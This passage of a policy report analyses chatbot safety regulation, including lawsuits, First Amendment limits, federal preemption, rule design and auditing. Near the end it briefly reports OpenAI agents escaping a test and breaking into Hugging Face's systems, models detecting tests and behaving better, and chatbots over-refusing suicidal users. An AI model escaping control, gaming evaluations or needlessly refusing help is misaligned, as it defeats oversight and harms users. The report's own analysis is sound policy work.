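Both models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added its new classifier against the jailbreak to Fable 5. The case took 19 days and connects an official action to a particular control more closely than any other here. But the problem was unusually narrow, since Anthropic could test whether one known technique still worked. The Commerce Department could hardly use a national security power to improve how companion apps respond to lonely teenagers.

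### Pressure and product changes, side by side

| Date | Pressure | What changed | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy orders Replika to stop using Italians' data | Replika ends erotic role-play | Timing only; the chief executive denied a link |
| March–April 2023 | Italy gives OpenAI a similar order | ChatGPT asks Italian users their age | OpenAI presented this as its answer |
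| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces safeguards, including for minors | Timing; the company said its safety work had begun earlier |
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans for crisis safeguards, then adds parental controls | Timing, and a mention of "recent heartbreaking cases" |
| September–November 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies; more families sue Character.AI | Character.AI bans minors from open-ended chat | The company cited regulators' questions and news reports |
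| January 2026 | Several governments block or investigate Grok | X restricts edits of real people's pictures | X tied some of its blocks to local law |
| February 2026 | Canadian ministers summon OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI loosens its criteria for calling the police | OpenAI described the change in a letter to ministers |
| June–July 2026 | The Commerce Department forces two Claude models offline | Anthropic adds a classifier | The classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted the order |
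| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Timing only; OpenAI had introduced age prediction in January |

Companies have a reason not to say that a lawsuit led to a safety improvement, because the other side could treat that as an admission that the old product was unsafe. American courts usually don't accept later repairs as proof of fault, but companies are cautious anyway. So their silence is only weak evidence that the lawsuits had no effect. But companies were also responding to the press, legislators and their own test results, often in the same month.

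### Is liability a good way to get controls built?

People can sue a chatbot company for harm even if no law lists the controls its chatbot must have. In California, one way to prove a design defect is to show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible. The standard can therefore rise without a new law as companies adopt new controls. Now that OpenAI and Meta alert parents when a teenager seems to be in danger, another company will find it harder to argue that such a system isn't feasible.

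Lawsuits can also compensate families, which most penalties in chatbot statutes do not. And they can reveal what a company knew, because each side must hand over relevant documents. The San Francisco cases will share that exchange of documents, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

A confidential settlement removes much of this benefit. The Garcia case ended without other operators learning which safeguards would have been enough. Compensation also depends on the company having money. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits, and people with claims against Character Technologies may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

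Liability comes too late to protect the person who was harmed, and it works better for some harms than others. A family can sue over a death, although they must prove that the chatbot helped cause it, but few people will sue because a chatbot gradually replaced their friends.

Lawsuits may also encourage the wrong controls. A harmful reply can cost a company millions, while an unhelpful refusal costs it almost nothing, so the cheapest way to limit liability is to end any conversation that mentions suicide. Habib's father criticises ChatGPT for not doing this, but cutting off a suicidal user can also do harm. A jury will see the conversation that preceded one death, but not the conversations in which a chatbot helped someone by continuing to talk.

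So far, OpenAI has not adopted blanket refusal. After the Raines sued, it trained ChatGPT to keep talking supportively and added alerts to parents. A small operator that cannot pay for clinicians and reviewers may find blanket refusal more tempting.

Monitoring creates a similar problem, because a company that looks harder for danger gives future plaintiffs more evidence. OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It cannot say quite the same about Tumbler Ridge, where its software had flagged the attacker's account and its staff had discussed it. This is a reason to require monitoring by statute rather than rely on companies' fear of being sued.

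Statutes can in turn strengthen lawsuits. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a law meant to protect people can count as evidence of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy describes eight early cases, four of which use this doctrine. If a state requires chatbots to have a crisis protocol, a family whose child used a chatbot without one may not have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have included one.

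## Could courts or Congress overturn these rules?

Companies can ask a court to block a state's chatbot law for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and Congress can override the law with a federal one. The most useful rulings for predicting how courts will treat chatbot laws concern pornography sites, app stores, video games and social media, so lawyers on both sides have to argue by comparison with those cases.

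### Is a chatbot's reply speech, and whose?

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT to refuse a request, but it may stop New York from ordering OpenAI to do so. That depends partly on whether a chatbot's reply counts as speech, and it isn't obvious who the speaker would be.

An AI company has constitutional rights, though its chatbot doesn't because it isn't a person. The company can argue that it expresses itself by writing behaviour rules and training a model to follow them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to carry as expression. But nobody at an AI company writes or approves individual replies, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion in *Moody* that leaving choices about posts to AI might weaken their constitutional protection.

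Users also have a right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist publications from abroad. It relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, regardless of whether the foreign publishers had any. A company can similarly argue that its users have a right to read a chatbot's replies, whoever the speaker is.

Character Technologies used this argument in the Garcia case. Judge Conway accepted part of it in a ruling of 21 May 2025, which Garcia (2025) attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed, in an earlier case, to defend the rights of her young male customers. Character Technologies could likewise defend its users' rights, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech.

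According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intention to convey a message, which a machine lacks. Conway agreed with the company that this test comes from cases about conduct, such as burning a flag, but she wrote that speech must still be expressive. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music. Conway found that the company had not explained how the two were alike, and she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

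The judge could have ruled differently later in the case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes how the company asked for permission to appeal immediately, with FIRE's support. The case settled before a higher court could decide, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the ruling plainly wrong on this point, because words strung together are speech. Goldman thinks the only real question is who is speaking. He also rejects Conway's distinction between the app's defects, which she let Garcia sue over, and the ideas expressed in it. In his view, nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it tells people.

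Goldman is probably right that higher courts will treat most chatbot replies as speech. If they did not, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that a government with such power could change what people understand about the past and present. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues by contrast that a government allowed to restrict a product in the real world may also restrict its digital counterpart. That argument supports an age check better than a rule about opinions. Even if courts treat replies as speech, some rules about them can still be constitutional.

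### How hard the state has to argue

Courts use different tests for different kinds of rule, and the choice of test often decides the case:

| What the rule does | Usual test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Affects speech regardless of its content, or only incidentally | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not much greater than necessary |
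| Restricts commercial speech, such as an advert | A form of intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest |
| Makes a business disclose plain, undisputed facts about what it sells | A lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case | A reasonable link to an interest such as preventing deception, and no undue burden |
| Makes a business deliver the government's own message | Usually strict scrutiny | As in the first row |

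A law subject to strict scrutiny is very hard to defend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused harm. A state that defends a chatbot law with surveys of lonely or depressed users will have the same problem, so randomised trials would help it more.

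California's default time limits apply regardless of what the chatbot writes, so a court might apply intermediate scrutiny to them. Even then, the state would have to explain why it chose two hours, a limit that none of the trials supports. The state could point out that parents can lift the limit.

### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. NHPR's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the conservative majority, stressed the importance of shielding children from sexually explicit content. Minors have no constitutional right to such material, so a state may keep it from them. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The three dissenters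 wanted strict scrutiny because the law made adults prove their age to see material they had a right to see.

Most chatbot conversations are not sexual, and minors have a right to ask about algebra, politics or their parents' divorce. So the decision clearly supports requiring an age check before erotic role-play, but gives much less support for requiring one before ordinary chat.

A second Texas law, which covers far more than pornography, requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. On 23 December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it as a probable violation of the First Amendment. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get parents' permission before letting a teenager in (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

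A federal appeals court then let Texas enforce the law while the state's appeal was pending. In its order of 4 June, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit said Pitman had probably been wrong to apply strict scrutiny. It reasoned that an app store's listings propose commercial transactions, and that users give their data in exchange for "free" apps. The court concluded that the law should face intermediate scrutiny at most, and might not regulate speech at all. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join this reasoning.

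On 6 July, the Supreme Court declined to intervene and gave no explanation. This doesn't mean the justices think the law is constitutional. When they also let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media in August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Mississippi's law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025).

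Other appeals are also making age checks easier to defend. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, report that in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled in favor of an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick considers the decision a moral panic and thinks the technology industry made a mistake by mostly staying out of the pornography case.

The appeals court's reasoning about Texas would apply well to California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which also applies when someone sets up a device and downloads apps. It fits poorly with New York's second chatbot law, which makes adults prove their age before a chatbot may give them an opinion, so the check depends on what the chatbot will write. New York can argue that adults may use the rest of the chatbot without a check, and that operators must offer a method that preserves anonymity or needs no government identification.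 Georgia's law looks safest because it ties age checks to the risk of sexually explicit content. California's Adam's Law falls in between, since an operator can avoid checks by giving all users the protections meant for children.

Neither New York nor California is in the Fifth or Sixth Circuit, so their federal courts may disagree with both decisions.

### Notices that a chatbot is AI

A rule requiring companies to tell users they are talking to AI is probably the easiest to defend. The notice is short, true and undisputed, and it concerns the company's own product. California's 2025 law requires it only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, which closely matches the purpose of the lenient test for disclosures, preventing deception.

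Companies can object that this test comes from cases about advertising, while a chatbot notice interrupts a conversation. They could also cite the experiment in which nearly all participants already knew they were talking to AI, and argue that a notice would therefore prevent little or no deception. That argument is stronger against the reminder New York requires every three hours than against a single notice at the start.

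Technology companies are already challenging related laws in several states that require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argues in a suit against Minnesota that such labels force companies to deliver the state's message. In 2025 a federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law, and the state has appealed. NetChoice is also challenging warning laws in California (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and in New York, where it sued on 13 November 2026 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

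None of these suits challenges a chatbot law, but they will help settle how much a state can make a technology company tell its users. If courts strike down social media warning labels because the claim that social media may damage teenagers' mental health is scientifically disputed, the chatbot notice should survive, since telling users "this is AI" makes no such claim.

### Referrals to a crisis line

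A referral to a crisis line is harder to classify, because it tells users about someone else's service. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, tell women about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice did not describe the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

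A company could argue that a required referral has the same flaw, and that the state could advertise its helpline itself. In the Minnesota suit, NetChoice relies on a line of cases that protect a right not to speak. But few companies object to telling a suicidal person about the 988 line, and most leading assistants already do so. Preventing suicide is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have, and the duty applies only when a user shows signs of danger. Public advertising is a poor substitute for giving the user the number in the conversation when those signs appear.

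The state's case is weaker on whether these messages lead people to seek help, because there is little evidence that they do. A judge applying strict scrutiny might hold that against the state, but probably wouldn't strike down such a small requirement because of it.

A duty to stop talking would be harder to defend. FIRE opposes a New York bill, S 5668, that would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user mentions possible self-harm. A shutdown stops all speech to that user, including helpful speech, so the state would find it much harder to show that no less restrictive rule would work.

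California's requirement that companies prevent chatbot content about suicide also restricts speech because of its subject. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, but let the state punish people who assisted a suicide, even if only with words. A court that followed this distinction might let a state forbid a chatbot from giving instructions to a suicidal user, but not from discussing the ethics of assisted dying. Chatbot laws that protect only minors have a better chance of being upheld than Minnesota's law, which also covered adults.

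### Bans on opinions and flattery

New York's ban on giving minors personal opinions looks the most likely to be overturned. It restricts speech based on content and has nothing to do with sexual material, the main subject on which the Supreme Court lets states limit what minors may read. The flattery clause may be even more vulnerable in one respect, because a court could see it as favouring one viewpoint over another, which the First Amendment almost never allows. For example, a chatbot could tell a student that an essay is poor but might break the law by calling it excellent.

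New York's best defence is that it regulates how a product treats a child without restricting ideas. The student can still get any information about essays that a chatbot can provide. A chatbot's opinion is also arguably misleading, because nobody holds it and the company may not know what it will be until the chatbot produces it. Trials found that friendlier chatbots increase attachment and that flattering ones make people surer they are right, so the state has better evidence of causation than California had about video games.

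But that evidence comes mostly from adults, and it does not justify a ban on every compliment or opinion. Goldman quotes an Illinois federal court that rejected claims that the game Roblox was addictive: "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful." A narrower rule would be easier to defend. California's, for example, covers only praise out of proportion to the context and requires reasonable measures to prevent it.

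The vague wording further weakens New York's position, because companies that cannot tell what the law forbids will stop their chatbots from saying things it allows. The appeals court in the Texas case was fairly tolerant of vague wording because no law can be perfectly precise. But it was dealing with phrases such as "material changes", which courts have much more practice interpreting than "flattery".

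Some of New York's twelve restrictions would be harder to overturn than others. States have long been able to keep sexual material from minors, and the ban on claiming to be human targets a factual deception. Since *Moody*, anyone who challenges a whole law must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outnumber its valid ones. A company might therefore do better to challenge only the clauses on opinions and flattery. If it won, most of the twelve would remain in force.

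Court challenges to these rules could take a long time, as a Texas case shows. A July 2026 ruling partly upheld a block on another Texas law, which requires companies to filter content for minors. The full Fifth Circuit has since agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. Companies may have to decide what to build while the rules are repeatedly blocked and reinstated.

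### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because senators feared it would block laws protecting children.

President Trump also targeted state AI laws in an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers burdensome, and officials to look at withholding some federal money from states with such laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so New York's and California's laws remain in force unless a court or Congress acts.

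The order also called for a proposed federal law to replace state AI laws, but exempted child safety from that proposal. This exemption probably protects Adam's Law and New York's second law from the proposed law. It does not formally cover the task force's lawsuits, and it does not clearly cover rules that protect adults, such as the crisis protocols that both states required in 2025.

Bills in Congress would pull in different directions:

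- The *GUARD Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify every user's age. It is stricter than any of the state laws.
- The *KIDS Act*, a package that the House Energy and Commerce Committee considered in March 2026, includes chatbot rules more like the 2025 state laws, with notices, crisis information and suggested breaks. It would also override state laws on the matters it covers.
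- The *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. It would largely settle the argument in the OpenAI cases over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

One national rule would be much simpler for companies than a dozen state ones, but it matters more to users whether states can still set stricter rules. A federal law that required a break reminder every three hours and stopped states from going further could override California's one-hour session rule. It might also override Oregon's requirement to do something more when a user keeps talking about suicide.

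Congress has to obey the First Amendment too. The GUARD Act would make adults prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot and would keep minors from an entire kind of conversation, whether or not it is sexual. It could well be harder to defend in court than most of the state laws.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's replies?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, probably doesn't protect an AI company when its own model writes the text. The law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. But a company loses that protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, and a chatbot's operator does much more than pass on a message.

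Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect text that AI generates, although the Court did not decide the point. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. Section 230 might still protect a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word. It might also cover a character description that a user wrote and published on Character.AI, but the model writes the character's replies.

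## How should a rule be written and checked?

A chatbot law that survives in court makes users safer only if companies respond by building safeguards that work. Whether they do depends on what the law requires and whether anyone can check that they have complied.

### Four ways to write a rule

A legislature that wants to stop chatbots encouraging self-harm could require a specific control, such as a helpline message, or a specific result, such as a maximum failure rate on a test. It could also require companies to study the risk and manage it themselves, or to publish information in the hope that publicity changes their behaviour.

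Which kind of rule to choose depends on how similar the companies are and how easily officials can measure the harm, according to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). If companies work in much the same way and their technology changes slowly, officials can find one control that suits them all. If officials can measure the harm easily, they can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. If companies differ and the harm is hard to measure, officials may do best to require a planning process. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a simple version of a planning requirement when its purpose is to make managers notice the harm they cause.

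*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI mostly calls for planning rules because it has so many uses and changes so quickly. The paper allows exceptions where the danger is specific. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks for instructions for self-harm.

Requiring a control can be hard to distinguish from requiring a result. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, quotes a court's 1988 observation that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is much like requiring cars to have lights. The difference matters more for chatbots, because a chatbot can show a helpline number and still help a user plan a suicide.

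### Complying without making anyone safer

A company could satisfy any of the four kinds of rule on self-harm and leave its users no safer:

| Kind of rule | Example | How a company could comply without making users safer |
|---|---|---|
| Names a control | Show a crisis line's number when a user mentions suicide | Show the number, then let the chatbot go along with the user's plan |
| Names a result | Encourage self-harm in no more than one in 1,000 test conversations | Train the model on the test questions, or make it refuse to discuss suicide at all |
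| Requires a risk process | Assess the risk, choose safeguards and keep records | Write a thorough report and choose weak safeguards |
| Requires disclosure | Publish the number of crisis referrals each year | Publish a number that nobody can interpret |

Grok came close to the first of these in Singapore's test, where it recognised the danger in most conversations and often made it worse.

A rule that requires a particular result can also do harm if it measures only one thing. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes how American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults found them hard to open too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. If a test counted only harmful replies, a chatbot that ended every conversation with a suicidal user would get a perfect score. The test would also need to count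 unhelpful refusals.

Under a process rule, companies may "go through the motions", as Coglianese and Crum put it. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but the companies don't have to follow their plans or make them public. Even so, Coglianese and Crum cite research linking such planning laws to lower toxic air pollution, and food safety planning rules to fewer illnesses.

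American food safety rules go further than the Massachusetts law. A meat processor must find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor them and record what it does when something goes wrong. Inspectors can read these records and take their own samples, so a processor with a good plan is still responsible for bad meat. A chatbot regulator could take its own samples by opening test accounts.

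### Which duties a tester can check

A tester can check California's one-hour session limit in just over an hour. Other duties need much more preparation:

| Duty | A possible test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| End a child's session after an hour | Chat for 61 minutes on a 15-year-old's account | A rule on how long the break must last |
| Keep memory off by default | Mention a pet's name, then ask for it in a new chat | Very little |
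| Refer suicidal users to help | Send plain statements and hints, many times each | Agreement on which hints should count |
| Avoid excessive flattery | Ask for opinions on work of known quality | A definition, a test set and a tolerated error rate |
| Avoid encouraging emotional reliance | Follow conversations for weeks | Agreement on when support becomes reliance |

To test for flattery, a regulator could collect 500 school essays that several teachers have already marked, and ask the chatbot to comment on each. The regulator could count a comment as flattery if the praise would suit an essay more than one grade better than the average grade the teachers gave it. It would then have to decide how many such comments to tolerate. The test would cover only essays, so it would not show how the chatbot responds to a 15-year-old who wants to leave school and become a streamer.

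Lawyers may eventually supply better test questions. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) builds a test from court decisions that settle what counts as practising law. It also uses such tests to detect changes in chatbots over time. A test for flattery cannot be built this way yet, because there are no court decisions on it.

Measurement is improving, though. When Liao and colleagues published their comparison in 2026, they knew of no earlier repeatable test that compared companion apps and general assistants under the same conditions. Rules that specify a result become more practical as such tests become cheaper and more reliable.

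Some results that rules require can't yet be measured. According to ITIF, Utah requires tests to ensure that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. To apply that rule strictly, someone would have to measure how often therapists harm comparable patients.

### What "reasonable measures" can mean

Because a chatbot's answers vary, a single conversation proves little about its safeguards. A tester has to run many. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is:

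*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 conversations in a row without a failure, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would still fail about 1,000 times in a million such conversations, so a company could take every sensible precaution and still harm someone.

California's phrase "reasonable measures" must therefore cover the company's efforts as well as the chatbot's replies. A court could ask whether the company measured its failure rate and whether it ignored an easy improvement, such as the short system prompt that reduced failures in the SAFE-Teen tests. A company that had not tried anything similar would struggle to defend its measures as reasonable.

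A court could also compare a company with its competitors. The wide gap between Claude and Character.AI in Singapore's test suggests that better safeguards were possible. This comparison works less well if the whole industry is bad at something, such as noticing hints.

All of this requires good records. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an advice chatbot whose operator did not log the randomness setting used for each reply. Two people could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nobody could later work out why. Staff reviewed only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily replies, far too few to reliably detect a 5% change in quality.

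### What companies must report in California

From 1 July 2027, operators must send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), the report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and its protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". The report must not contain personal information, and the office will post the report's data online.

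The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because companies do not have to report how many users they have or how many people their software missed. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 conversations, the company would make 70 referrals at the highest threshold and miss half of the people at risk. At the lowest threshold, it would make 1,085 referrals and miss only one in twenty. More referrals would be a good sign in that case, but the number could also rise because of false alarms or more users in distress. The wording about prohibiting a response is also a problem because a cautious company might read it as a reason to end the conversation.

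Adam's Law requires much more. Under the text in GovBuddy, from July 2027 an operator that admits children must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed companion chatbot before releasing it. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise its test results, cite the public tests and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own. If it used only public tests, it must explain why. It must then take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

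By 2028, operators must also test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Chatbot laws rarely require companies to observe real users.

Adam's Law creates two channels for reporting incidents. Anyone can report a danger to a child directly to the operator, and by 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to complain to the state. But the operator has no duty to pass its reports on to the state. If ten parents each told the operator about the same fault, the state might not hear of it unless one of them also complained to it directly. Coglianese and Crum favour a mandatory central reporting system, which could reveal whether separate incidents share a technical cause.

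Another Californian law, SB 53, does require the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But the law defines these incidents so narrowly that it did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

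### Audits, and what stays confidential

Operators must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a companion chatbot if that is later. They must repeat the audit every two years, and also before making any substantial change that their own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. This will probably exempt most companion apps, which did worst in independent tests.

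The state and the public will see different amounts of this information:

| Information | What the state receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on crisis referrals | The whole report | The data, on a state website |
| Risk assessment | Nothing routinely | A general description of the company's protections |
| Audit report | A summary; the full report if the attorney general has cause to request it | A general summary on the company's website |
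| Incidents reported to the company | Nothing routinely | Nothing |

The company can remove trade secrets and private details from the full report before handing it over. The report stays confidential, although the attorney general can use it to enforce the law. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of a crisis detector's weaknesses could help people evade it. But the failure rate on a standard test would reveal no trade secrets, and the law doesn't specifically require companies to publish one.

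The audit also has no pass mark. The auditor describes the company's policies, its safeguards and how far the company departed from the law. Another Californian law might help. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* announces SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI. In the version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would write minimum and more advanced standards for AI auditors to apply.

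### What auditors need to see

New York City's law on hiring software shows how little an audit law can achieve. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly bias audit of software that helps them choose staff. But the law doesn't require them to correct any bias the audit finds, and it lets them decide whether it covers them. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The rules also leave auditors to decide what access and evidence they need, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

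Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor's access to a model matters by training software to carry out simulated audits. In one task, a developer sometimes cheated by sending the auditor a model's answer to a different question. An auditor given only the answers detected this no better than chance, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the average score to about 0.7.

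The models in that task were small and artificial, but a second task used four large language models. The auditor had to detect lies, and seeing one layer of the models' internal calculations helped more than thousands of extra transcripts. With full access and all the transcripts, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. A third task measured whether a model treated two groups differently, and there asking the model more questions helped more than examining its internal calculations.

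Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm resembles the third task, because the evidence is in the replies. An auditor mainly needs to have many conversations with the real product, including on teenage accounts. Internal access would help confirm that the company had not supplied a safer version for the audit.

Adam's Law guarantees auditors neither of these. It gives them the documents they reasonably need, but the company may require them to read these on its premises without taking notes. An auditor could therefore rely entirely on tests that the company designed, ran and wrote up. Voluntary access can be narrow too. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved.

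### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose someone else next time. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

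California has adopted a weaker protection. From 2029, AI auditors must register with the state and may not have financial or business ties that would impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). While auditing a company, they may not negotiate for a job there. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law does not mention this. The company still picks and pays the auditor. It may also finish its first audit in 2028, before auditors have to register.

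### Passing the test and changing afterwards

Companies can also improve their results on a test without improving their products. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years while its cars passed official tests. Other companies have tailored their products to a test without breaking the rules. From 2007, European taxes and regulations began to depend on fuel use in laboratory tests, so carmakers gained more from low results. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* describes a study of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers, which found that the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road widened sharply at the same time.

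If a chatbot company trains its model on published test questions about suicide, the model might do well on those questions but badly on new ones. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual. Auditors can limit both problems by keeping some questions secret, replacing them often and using accounts that look ordinary.

Even an honest result goes out of date. The operator of the advice chatbot in *Governance-as-Code* rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks. The share of answers containing invented information rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody reassessed the system. Auditors visited only once a quarter, and California's audits will be even less frequent, at two years apart.

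California's extra audit for risky changes might not catch this, because it depends on the company noticing the added risk. OpenAI's automated tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a risk assessment might well have shown no increase. Asking the chatbot a fixed set of questions after every update would be cheaper and faster than a full audit.

### Side effects

ITIF warns that vague duties will lead companies to restrict helpful material on subjects such as mental health and eating disorders. This is plausible because lawsuits create the same incentive, but there is little direct evidence. Researchers do not appear to have measured refusals before and after a chatbot law took effect. The closest evidence comes from filters that companies adopted voluntarily, such as the one on Grok's website, which seems to have blocked advice to suicidal users along with dangerous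 information.

The evidence that companies will withdraw products is stronger. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed persona features in their general assistants before China's rules took effect. Companies may also bar children to avoid most of Adam's Law. A 14-year-old who gets past the age check would then lack the law's protections for children, although the crisis protocol for users of all ages would still apply.

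Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that brings in $500 million a year, but 10% from one that brings in $2 million. California's exemption avoids this problem but leaves children who use small apps with less protection. Differences between state laws also add to costs. In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Protzmann expects companies to face pressure to adopt one nationwide standard instead of adapting their chatbots to each state. If they do, the strictest states could in effect set the rules for the others. She also points out that companies must learn more about users' ages while trying to collect less personal data.

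Users may move to services that ignore the law. In a 2025 study of American age checks for pornography, David Lang and colleagues found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for its largest non-compliant rival rose by nearly half. Searches for software that hides a user's location rose by about a quarter. The study measured searches rather than visits and could not separate teenagers from adults. But switching chatbots is as easy as switching pornography sites, and some people will download a model that has no operator. Most teenagers probably won't do that, because switching to another app is easier.

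### What the interest groups want

ITIF, which broadly shares the technology industry's objections, wants narrow definitions, parental controls and an optional setting that marks a device as a child's. It wants companies to agree on safety standards, including what to do when a user mentions self-harm. But it also supports legal requirements for crisis protocols and for California's yearly reports on them.

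Child-safety groups want the law to do more. Common Sense Media backs New York's ban on particular features. Fairplay, which campaigns against harmful marketing to children, wrote a model bill with the Consumer Federation of America and the privacy group EPIC. More than 70 organisations have endorsed the bill, which treats chatbots as products and sets out when companies must pay for the harm they cause. It would also ban companies from training chatbots on what minors write.

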